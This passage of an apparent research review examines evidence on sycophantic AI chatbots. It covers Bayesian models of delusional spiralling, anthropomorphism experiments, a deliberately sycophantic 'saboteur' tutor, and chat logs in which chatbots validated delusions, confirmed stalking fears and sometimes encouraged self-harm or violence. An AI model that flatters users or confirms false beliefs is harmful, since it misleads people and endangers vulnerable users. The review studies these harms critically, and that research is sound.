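Other traits better predicted who followed the chatbot's answers. In the first study, each extra standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, and trust also predicted who followed the chatbot in the second study. Need for closure roughly doubled the odds of following the chatbot's answers (95% interval 1.05 to 4.25), but Shaw and Nave measured it only in the first study. People completed all the trait questionnaires after the puzzles, so a good or bad experience with the chatbot could have affected their responses, especially those about trust.

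A person's motivation can also change. In a third study, Shaw and Nave offered some participants money for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. People can therefore check an AI more carefully when they have a reason to, though even these participants followed most of its wrong answers. Because the researchers combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which mattered more.

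These experiments tested reliance on AI, not flattery. The chatbot's wrong answers were often the ones people would think of first, so it may sometimes have confirmed a mistaken guess, as a sycophantic AI would. But it did not adapt its answers to each person's beliefs. Its mistakes were also easier to check than most sycophantic replies, because people can work out the correct answer to a puzzle.

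### Why good reasoning may not be enough

Batista and Griffiths argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that sycophancy can mislead people even if they reason perfectly and have no wish to be proved right. This happens because a sycophantic AI selects evidence that fits the user's belief, and the user treats that evidence as a fair sample.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest when written with odds:

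odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose 30 people try to guess a rule about three numbers. The true rule is "three different even numbers up to 20, in rising order", which allows 120 sequences. A narrower rule, "even numbers that go up by two each time", allows only eight of them. After seeing 2-4-6, every player thinks the two rules are equally likely. When an AI asks for a guess, 15 players give the narrow rule and 15 give the true one.

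A sycophantic AI now shows each player an example that fits their guess. Someone who guessed the narrow rule might see 8-10-12. If the AI were choosing at random from the sequences that fit the correct rule, the chance of seeing this one would be 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 120 under the broader one. The sequence would therefore be 15 times as likely under the narrow rule, and the player's confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to about 94%. A second example that fits, such as 12-14-16, would raise it to 99.6%.

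The player calculated correctly but made a false assumption about where the example came from. The AI would have shown a sequence that goes up by two whichever rule was correct, because that was what the player had guessed. The example was therefore no evidence for either rule, and the player should have stayed at 50%.

The table compares the 30 players after one example from the sycophantic AI with what we would expect if the AI had chosen examples at random from the true rule.

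| After one example | Sycophantic AI | Unbiased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Players about 94% sure of the wrong rule | 16 | 2 |
| Players certain of the true rule | 14 | 28 |
| Average belief in the wrong rule | 50% | about 6% |

With the sycophantic AI, all 15 players who guessed the narrow rule become more confident in it. Of the 15 who guessed the true rule, we would expect one to be misled as well, by a sequence that happens to go up by two. The average belief in the wrong rule is still exactly 50%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing, even though each player has become more certain of one rule or the other. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same with any number of possible rules, provided people guess each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it.

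### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this argument with 557 people, using a similar game in which the true rule was that all three numbers were even. Everyone started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The AI, a version of GPT-5.1, then gave them a new sequence, and they did the same in two more rounds. The table shows how many people found the rule by the end and how much their confidence changed.

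| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary AI had almost the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who received random sequences found the rule about five times as often as those who used the ordinary AI, and became much less confident. Somewhat more people left the random version early, perhaps because it was frustrating. But even if everyone who left is counted as having failed, about a quarter of the random-sequence group found the rule.

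The evidence is less clear on whether contradicting people helps. The difference in how often people found the rule with an AI that confirmed their guesses and one that contradicted them could have been due to chance (p = 0.143). The difference in confidence was much clearer, and it remained among people who never found the rule. They became 10.5 points more confident when the AI confirmed their guesses and 15.8 points less confident when it contradicted them.

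A fifth version of the AI enthusiastically praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show. With it, 11.8% of people found the rule, more than with the ordinary AI. So praise doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, which fits the idea that selected evidence can mislead people even without flattery.

Batista and Griffiths did not measure need for cognition, so careful thinkers may have done better than others. Careful thinkers also had little chance to use their skills, because they could not ask for a sequence that would break their rule or look for examples elsewhere, as they might in real life. The game was about numbers and took a median of 5.4 minutes, so the results may not carry over to policy discussions like those Naveed and Fain studied.

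### Does it help to know that the AI is sycophantic?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. "Delusional spiralling" means becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after talking to a chatbot at length. The simulated users follow Bayes' rule perfectly, so careless reasoning cannot explain any false beliefs they form.

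In one version, vaccines are safe, but the simulated user is unsure whether they are. In each round, the user expresses an opinion, with a probability that matches how strongly they believe it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, and may make it up. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are unsafe.

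Spirals happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply, and almost never with an impartial one. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic 10% of the time caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

Making the chatbot tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the model, when a user suggests that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports this 64% of the time, so a truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot can usually find something to report. When the user suggests that vaccines are safe, the chatbot reports evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. Once users are more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, they express that opinion so often that most of the evidence they receive supports it. This makes them more certain, and therefore more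 likely to repeat it.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and who estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation. These users spiralled much less often. When the chatbot was very sycophantic, they noticed that it kept agreeing with them and largely ignored what it said. They avoided the false belief but did not learn the truth either, because they had no other source of information.

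Knowing about sycophancy helped users less when the chatbot was only sometimes sycophantic. When 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, informed users still spiraled significantly more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. They were also more likely to spiral with a truthful sycophantic chatbot than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths look more like ordinary evidence, which makes the bias harder to detect.

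Some real cases fit this. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusional spirals made the news, both came to suspect that their chatbots were being sycophantic but kept spiralling. The warning labels described earlier did not reduce a sycophantic AI's influence either.

However, the simulations involve no real people and cannot show how common spiralling is. The simulated users start out undecided, whereas most people would start out thinking an outlandish belief is very unlikely, and Chandra and colleagues found that spirals are rarer when users begin with a stronger belief in the truth. They also describe their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well we can expect people to resist sycophancy, but this holds only for people who take the chatbot's evidence seriously and have no other source of evidence. A stubborn person who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would be a worse reasoner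 but would never spiral.

Unlike the simulated users, real people can also leave the chat and ask a doctor. If need for cognition protects people from sycophancy, it may do so mainly by making them more likely to check other sources. But it could also keep them talking to the chatbot for longer than less curious people would. Someone who loves working through a new theory of physics might spend a hundred rounds on it with an encouraging chatbot.

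## Does attributing a mind to an AI make its agreement more persuasive?

There is little evidence so far that a flattering AI has more influence on people who see a mind in it. In experiments, making an AI sound friendlier, or telling people that its replies came from a human, did not noticeably change how much sycophancy shifted their judgement. But these experiments did not measure how readily each person sees minds in machines.

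### Two explanations

Attributing a mind to an AI should make its agreement more persuasive if approval persuades people because they believe the approver understood the situation and could have disapproved. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding, and it replies that he was. The reply shouldn't reassure him much if he thinks of the chatbot as a program that produces likely text, but if he thinks it understood and could have disapproved, he can count it as a second opinion in his favour. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises a similar concern, that people who falsely attribute mental states to an AI may trust it when they shouldn't.

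The rival explanation is that people may accept a chatbot's verdict without attributing a mind to it, because they think it has no feelings, no friends to protect and nothing to gain. Cheng and colleagues favour this explanation, warning that people wrongly see machines as more objective and authoritative than humans.

The two explanations differ on who should be most susceptible. If agreement is persuasive because people see a mind in the AI, those with high scores on the IDAQ, the questionnaire on anthropomorphism, should be easier to influence. If it is persuasive because the AI seems neutral, the most susceptible may be people who regard a chatbot as a tool, many of whom would have low scores. Each explanation could also be true of different people, in which case IDAQ scores might predict very little.

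### A friendlier style

In study 2a, Cheng and colleagues varied both the style of the AI's reply and whose side it took. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same. For the man who announced his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, the neutral reply began "You're not in the wrong", while the friendly one began "Hey there" and told him not to beat himself up.

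The table shows the effect of sycophancy with each style, calculated from the estimates in Cheng and colleagues' preprint. Moral trust is how honest, considerate and well-meaning participants thought the AI was, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy, neutral style | Effect of sycophancy, friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
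| Moral trust in the AI | +0.61 | about 0 |

The friendly style made almost no difference to how right people felt. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.51 to 0.38, so the friendly style is unlikely to have increased the effect by more than about a fifth. The result for willingness to repair is less conclusive. The interval runs from −0.65 to 0.22, so the friendly style could have increased the drop in willingness by up to half.

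A friendly tone raised moral trust in the critical AI by about 0.4 points but not in the sycophantic one, which is a little surprising. Perhaps people appreciate kindness more when they are being told they were wrong.

It is also unclear whether the friendly replies made people see more of a mind in the AI, because Cheng and colleagues list no question about this among their measures. A reader could easily take "Hey there" as a program imitating a friend. The results therefore show that a friendly style has little effect, but they leave open whether seeing a mind in the AI matters.

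### A reply from a human or an AI

Study 2b is a better test in one respect, because everyone agrees that humans have minds. Participants read the neutral replies from study 2a, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. If approval is more persuasive when it comes from a mind, sycophancy should have had a larger effect on participants who thought a person was responding.

Labeling the source as human did not significantly increase its effect on people, although they trusted the supposed human more. Moral trust was 1.09 points higher and trust in the source's competence was 0.56 points higher, so people evidently noticed the label and cared about it.

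The experiment could still have missed a moderate difference. The published intervals suggest it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points, nearly half the average effect of 1.55, in how much sycophancy made people feel they were in the right. Opposing effects could also have cancelled out, since people might give a human's agreement more weight because a human understands family quarrels, and less because a human might be biased. The experiment changed both beliefs at once, so it can't separate their effects.

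Trust in health advice also often depended more on the nature of the advice than on its source, according to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*. People particularly considered whether the advice matched their expectations. Sycophantic advice usually does, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

### Perceived objectivity

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how objective the source seemed. Each unit of perceived objectivity increased sycophancy's effect on feeling in the right by 0.72 points and made its effect on willingness to repair more negative by 0.52 points. Both results remained significant after adjustment for multiple testing. They are among the largest differences between people in any experiment on sycophantic AI, and they appear to support the second explanation.

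However, participants probably rated the source's objectivity after its reply had already influenced them, or failed to. The published article does not state when they gave this rating, but it describes the procedure as minimally adapted from study 2a, in which every rating came after the reply. Participants were also rating the particular source that had just replied to them.

The result could arise even if perceived objectivity influences no one, because people may judge a source's objectivity after deciding whether to accept its verdict. Suppose everyone would rate themselves 4 out of 7 for being in the right before reading a reply. Half accept whatever verdict they read and move 1.5 points towards it, while the other half ignore it. Those who accepted the verdict then call its source objective, and the others call it biased.

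| Reader | Rating after a sycophantic reply | Rating after a critical reply | Apparent effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the verdict, then called the source objective | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Ignored the verdict, then called the source biased | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In this example, people think the source is objective because they agree with it. A researcher who treated perceived objectivity as a stable trait would mistake it for a cause and conclude that sycophancy affects only people who think the source is objective.

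Comparing the average ratings of people who received sycophantic replies and people who received critical ones would not reveal the problem, because the same proportion of each group would call the source objective. Cheng and colleagues found similar proportions in participants' written impressions of the AI. About 7% of those who had received sycophantic replies described it as unbiased or objective, compared with 8% of those who had received critical ones. This shows that people don't readily recognise one-sidedness, but it doesn't show that seeing the AI as objective makes them easier to influence.

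Studies of robots show a similar pattern. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, showed 155 people videos of a robot guessing which shell hid an object. In some videos the robot was called Pepper, spoke aloud and pointed at the shell, while in others it had no name and displayed its answers on a tablet. People trusted the robot more when it guessed well, but making it humanlike did not significantly change how much its skill affected their trust. A second study, of 157 people, found the same pattern for how well-intentioned the robot was.

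How humanlike the robot *seemed* did moderate the link between how competent or warm people thought it was and how trustworthy they found it. But people made all these judgements after watching the same video, so a generally good impression could have affected every answer. In both lines of research, the impression people formed appeared to make a large difference, although the feature the researchers controlled made no detectable difference.

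A better test would assign beliefs about objectivity at random, for example by telling some people that the AI is designed to please its users. The warning labels described earlier were close to such a test, and they did not make a sycophantic AI less influential, which is some evidence against the second explanation too. People may respond to the reasons in a reply, whatever they believe about its source.

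### Intelligence and feelings

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see more of a mind in a language model are more likely to take its advice. The 410 people who rated ChatGPT's mental capacities also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right only about 62% of the time, roughly as often as people's own first answers.

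When the advice contradicted them, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by roughly 3 or 4 percentage points for every 10 points on the 100-point scale. Those who thought it had more capacity for feelings, such as happiness and fear, switched slightly less often, although this relationship was weak.

People who gave ChatGPT higher ratings of consciousness were not more inclined to follow it either, at least on questions about populations. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

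People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT tended to say they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but their actual choices suggest that they didn't rely on it more. A survey that asked only about trust would therefore wrongly suggest that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it. Frequent users of social AI, such as Replika, likewise attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less often.

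The result for intelligence fits either explanation of why approval persuades, since people can think a system is good at reasoning and remembering whether they see it as a mind or as a reliable machine. The result for feelings is harder to fit with the first explanation. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts.

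Attributing feelings to an AI may matter more when the question is personal. Someone asking whether to apologise to a friend might value an adviser that can feel guilt, which wouldn't help with a question about the population of Colombia. More basically, the task measured how often people gave up their own answer when ChatGPT disagreed, whereas a sycophantic AI agrees.

### Praise and agreement together

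*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) suggests that seeming more human can make an AI's agreement less convincing. In its experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions started with a balanced overview and then shifted towards the user's opinion, while the other two kept giving both sides. In each pair, one version praised the user and the other was neutral and professional.

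Praise increased people's sense of human contact with the chatbot from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, and people who felt more of it tended to trust the chatbot more. But praise and agreement did not combine well. The table shows how authentic people found each version, also out of 7.

| Tone | Shifted towards the user's opinion | Gave both sides throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
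| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that both praised and agreed seemed the least authentic. Twenty-six people who used it were sceptical in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". When the chatbot's tone was neutral, agreeing made it seem more sincere. One man who used that version thought it had agreed with him because his points were good. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun argues that people often recognise excessive flattery but find this subtler kind of agreement much harder to detect.

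Attributing a mind to an AI could make its subtle agreement more persuasive and its blatant flattery less so. A person who treats a chatbot as a social partner may take its praise more seriously, but may also ask why it is being so nice, since only something with a mind can be insincere. This fits Lee's earlier finding that people liked a flattering computer more but were more suspicious of its claims.

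The evidence for this is thin, though. The combination of praise and agreement affected how authentic the chatbot seemed (p = 0.033), but Sun and Wang linked the combination to trust only through a statistical analysis of authenticity, not a direct difference between the groups. Participants also rated the complimentary versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 compared with 4.81), so it is hard to know how well the experiment tested praise.

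The conversations also produced no significant overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars, and most people moved by a point or less. Among those who started with a definite opinion, 73% of users of the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of users of the neutral, balanced one. But the average change reported for these people was slightly larger with the balanced chatbot (0.45 compared with 0.40), so the percentages are not clear evidence that agreement entrenched their views.

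### Why an AI's style is not a person's disposition

Even a perfect experiment on an AI's style, in which the researcher decides who gets which version, would not show whether people who readily anthropomorphise are more susceptible. That tendency is a trait people bring to the experiment, and it may affect how they respond to every version.

Suppose that half of a group sees a mind in any chatbot that writes fluently, and the other half never does, however friendly the chatbot is. Sycophancy moves the first half by 2.5 points and the second half by 1.5. Because a friendly tone makes no difference to either half, an experiment comparing chatbots with and without one would find the same average effect of 2.0 points for both. A researcher might conclude that anthropomorphism doesn't matter, even though the people who see a mind are one point more susceptible.

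A friendly style could also make sycophancy more effective for everyone to the same degree. Style would then matter, but IDAQ scores would not help predict who was most at risk.

If style affects different people in opposite directions, as suggested earlier, its average effect could be close to zero. To detect these opposing effects, researchers would have to test whether the combined effect of style and sycophancy varies with people's IDAQ scores, which requires an even larger sample than an ordinary moderator test.

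### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. It would measure participants' dispositional anthropomorphism with the IDAQ before randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or critical AI. Participants would describe a real conflict and rate how right they felt they were, then later discuss the conflict with the AI and repeat the rating.

The first rating would make the experiment more precise, because much of the variation in how right people feel has nothing to do with the AI. Detecting a plausible effect of IDAQ scores would take about 15,000 people, according to the rough calculation earlier. If first and second ratings correlated at 0.7, including the first rating in the analysis would roughly halve that number. Inviting only people about 1.5 standard deviations above or below the average IDAQ score would reduce it further, to about 3,400.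 That is still large, but about the size of Rathje and colleagues' experiment on political opinions.

Researchers would also need to ask how much intelligence and feeling people attribute to the chatbot, and how objective they think it is. They should ask after a short introduction to the chatbot but before it takes anyone's side. Otherwise, the chatbot could again influence the answers.

If people with high IDAQ scores moved further towards the sycophantic AI's view than people with low scores, they might be especially susceptible to flattery, or they might be more open to an AI's opinion in general, as may be true of AI enthusiasts. Their responses to the critical AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

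This design would still not prove that seeing a mind is the cause, because people with high IDAQ scores may differ from others in many ways. To test causation, researchers would have to change how much of a mind people attribute to the AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests a way, which is to describe language models to some people as companions before they use one. If the description made people see more of a mind in the chatbot but left sycophancy's effect unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence against the first explanation than findings based on replies that begin "Hey there".

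## How do expertise, age and mental illness change the risk?

Expertise, age and mental illness probably affect how much harm sycophantic AI does, but researchers have hardly tested whether they affect how strongly it influences people. Novices have more mistaken beliefs for a chatbot to agree with, and children and people with delusions may be harmed more when it does. Neither point shows that the same flattery changes these groups' beliefs more than other people's.

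### Knowledge of the subject

The most direct evidence on novices comes from a small experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs each to repair, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each.

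Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read each student's messages and listed any misconceptions. The researchers told one chatbot to be sycophantic about these misconceptions and gave the other no extra instructions, so it tended to correct them.

| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the program (100% = all planted errors fixed) | 4.8% | 49.3% |
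| Interactions in which students relied on unhelpful advice | 47.4% | 3% |

Students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree, so the difference came mainly from the chatbots' replies. Yet 17 of the 24 students noticed no difference related to sycophancy. Some blamed themselves for asking bad questions. One student, who had spent several rounds trying to fix irrelevant code, said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

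The gap would probably be smaller in everyday use. An ordinary chatbot has no helper with the solutions, and the researchers encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with.

The experiment also included no experts, so it cannot show that novices are more susceptible. Bo and colleagues gave students a short knowledge quiz but used the scores only to adjust their estimates, not to test whether sycophancy had a smaller effect on students who knew more.

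Novices could suffer more than experts even if they were no more susceptible, because more of their ideas may be wrong. Suppose a novice and an expert each put ten ideas to a chatbot that agrees with everything, and both always believe it. If six of the novice's ideas are wrong but only one of the expert's is, the novice ends up with five more confirmed mistakes. Experts may also be less susceptible because they are better at recognising bad advice. To show this, an experiment would have to give novices and experts the same number of wrong ideas.

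An expert's mistake can do more harm than a novice's. A student who fails to repair a practice program loses little except a chance to learn, while a surgeon could injure a patient if a chatbot praises a single mistaken idea. Expertise also offers less protection in a personal quarrel, because the user may know more about it than anyone else but is hardly impartial.

### Familiarity with the machine

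Knowing a subject is different from knowing how chatbots behave. A cardiologist who has never used a chatbot can recognise bad advice about heart disease but may not realise that chatbots tend to agree with people. A teenager who uses one every day may know that chatbots tend to agree but be unable to tell whether its medical advice is right.

Knowing that a computer is only a machine may not make experienced users harder to flatter. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people in general respond to computers socially, much as they respond to one another. They rejected the idea that people confuse media with real life only when they are young, inexperienced or distracted.

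*Experience as a moderator of the media equation* (Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, 2004) found that computer experience could make people respond more to flattery from a computer. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that, in this study, flattered people with a lot of experience felt better, tended to believe the computer was telling the truth and rated its performance more highly. People with little experience did not respond in this way.

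Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice makes using a computer automatic, so experienced users pay less attention and respond to flattery out of habit. This fits Lee's finding that people's extra suspicion of a flattering computer disappeared when they had another task to do. But Johnson and Gardner caution that there is very little evidence linking experience to social responses to computers.

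People can respond socially to a computer and still resist its influence. In a 2007 experiment, Johnson and Gardner assigned 60 students to work alone, in a team of people or in a team that included a computer. Experienced users whose team included a computer rated its information lower than other experienced users did, and moved their own answers less towards the computer's. The researchers interpret this as a social response, since people can be especially hard on a disappointing member of their own group.

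Newer evidence on chatbots suggests that familiarity with them might offer some protection. Bo and colleagues measured the accuracy of students' beliefs on a scale from −100 to 100 that gave more weight to confident answers. Sycophancy lowered this score by about 22 points among students who used chatbots less and by about 4 among those who used them more. However, this difference is based on just 24 students, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 34 points.

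In study 2a by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy also caused a smaller drop in willingness to repair a relationship among people who used AI more. The drop was 0.29 points smaller for each extra point on the study's measure of AI use, but this difference was not significant after adjustment for multiple testing (q = 0.16).

These results don't necessarily contradict the 2004 experiment. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has probably seen it praise poor ideas many times, whereas few computer users in 2004 would have had much experience of being flattered by a computer. Regular use might therefore make people less attentive in general but teach them to discount flattery.

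### Age

No published experiment seems to have compared how strongly the same sycophantic replies influence children, younger adults and older adults. Most of the evidence on young people is about how much they use chatbots or how they feel about them.

*I am here for you* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 280 adolescents rated a chatbot with a warm, "relational" style and one with a more "transparent" style. They found the relational chatbot more humanlike (4.03 vs. 3.30), felt closer to it (3.62 vs. 2.83) and trusted it slightly more (3.95 vs. 3.64), but did not find it significantly more helpful.

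The experiment showed that a chatbot's style affects adolescents' impressions of it, but did not vary whether the chatbot wrongly agreed with them. Among adults, a friendly tone did not make sycophancy noticeably more influential, so adolescents' greater trust in the warmer chatbot is only weak evidence that they are more susceptible to sycophancy.

Researchers could test children more directly. In *Social Presence and Children* (2004), a computer gave 42 children aged eight to ten either praise or neutral feedback. A modern version could vary whether the praise was deserved and include adults doing a task of similar difficulty for them.

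Surveys can't answer this question. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) looked for correlates of trust among 153 Chinese middle-school students, but trusting a chatbot is not the same as believing its flattery. Figures on use indicate only how many teenagers might encounter sycophancy in personal conversations, and even that depends heavily on the survey question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 13% of American teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used AI for companionship.

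The consequences may be worse for children. Cinoo Lee, one of Cheng's co-authors, told Education Week (2026) that the implications could be "even more critical" for the social development of children and teenagers. A nine-year-old whom a chatbot talks out of apologising is still learning how to apologise, whereas an adult has usually done it many times before. A teacher of eight- and nine-year-olds in New York said that pupils who used chatbots had become less willing to solve problems with one another. But this is one teacher's impression, and children who already disliked confrontation may be the ones who turn to chatbots.

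The closest evidence on older adults comes from age differences within ordinary adult samples. In study 2a by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy increased participants' moral trust in the AI, but the increase was about 0.5 points smaller for every additional 20 years of age. Participants' desire to use the AI again followed a similar pattern. Neither age difference was significant after adjustment, and both concern people's opinion of the AI rather than its influence on them.

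This gives no reason to think that older adults are generally more susceptible, but people who complete online experiments are unlikely to have serious memory problems. Someone with early dementia who asks a chatbot about a suspicious investment could be easier to influence and less able to recover from a financial loss, and these experiments would not show it.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

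Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence. They are one possible symptom of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. Sycophancy is a concern here because a chatbot that validates a strange idea removes one chance for the person to test it against reality.

Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

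A language model labelled each message using 28 categories. In a sample, its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement about 78% of the time. It classified 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. The chatbots presented the user or the user's ideas as highly significant in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.

Some form of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages according to one passage in the paper, and more than 80% according to another. The definition is broad enough to include summarising what the user has just written to show understanding, which a good therapist might also do. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these users received more sycophancy than other people.

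The chatbots' responses to users in crisis were inconsistent. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In the 82 messages where users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

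These numbers describe very harmful conversations, but they can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are. Many of the 19 participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others responded to announcements or came through journalists. The researchers also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion.

The logs also can't show what caused the delusions. A chatbot might create a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen one that was already developing. It might also just be where an ill person writes down beliefs they would have formed anyway. A delusion about AI isn't necessarily caused by AI, since technology featured in delusions long before chatbots existed. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

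After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. This order suggests that the chatbots followed the users' lead, but it doesn't show how much their replies then changed the users' beliefs. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages, perhaps because romance kept people talking or because people who were already absorbed were more likely to become romantic.

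Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical records, so they could not compare people with and without an earlier mental illness. In the news article *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Moore says cautiously that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

### Clinical evidence

Clinical reports have a similar problem. Moore and colleagues describe two. In a case study by Pierre and colleagues, one person became delusional while using a chatbot. Olsen and colleagues reviewed many psychiatric case notes and identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

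A psychiatrist can judge whether someone is ill far better than a language model reading chat logs can. But psychiatric notes mention chatbots only if the patient brings them up or the psychiatrist asks, which would make a count of chatbot-related illness too low. The notes may also mention chatbots that had nothing to do with the patient's illness, which would make the count too high. People who used a chatbot while unwell and came to no harm are unlikely to appear in the notes.

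Some chatbots may help people with a mental illness. Moore and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. The chatbot's design and the type of illness probably both matter. Reassurance that helps a person with depression get through an evening could be dangerous for someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them.

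Researchers could not ethically give people with psychosis a chatbot designed to flatter them, but they could recruit those who already use chatbots and randomly give some of them a less sycophantic version. If that group's delusions became weaker than those of people who kept using the ordinary version, that would be much stronger evidence than chat logs that sycophancy contributes to delusions.

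### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

A large, less selective sample gives a better idea of how often sycophancy might cause serious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, or to make judgements or act in ways that do not fit their own values.

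The researchers could rarely see what happened to a user afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They classed potential reality distortion as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
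|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | 0.33% | 300 |

Sharma and colleagues use "vulnerability" to mean distress or reduced judgement, for example during a mental health crisis, a bereavement or a period of isolation. This definition is broader than mental illness, and it does not refer to how much harm results from being influenced.

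The more vulnerable a user was, the greater the potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual harm were also more common when the user was more vulnerable. Claude most often risked distorting someone's view of reality through sycophantic validation. In one group of conversations, it repeatedly told users they were right that they were being stalked or watched, using words like "CONFIRMED", while their theories grew more elaborate.

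This is the best available evidence that distressed people have riskier conversations, but it doesn't show that they are more susceptible. They may discuss riskier topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The same language model also rated vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript. If a user described a conspiracy against them, the model could count that as both a sign of distress and a belief Claude had wrongly confirmed.

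Most conversations with severely vulnerable users did not involve severe reality distortion. Even if every case of severe distortion had occurred in these conversations, it would have affected only about 23% of them (0.076 ÷ 0.33).

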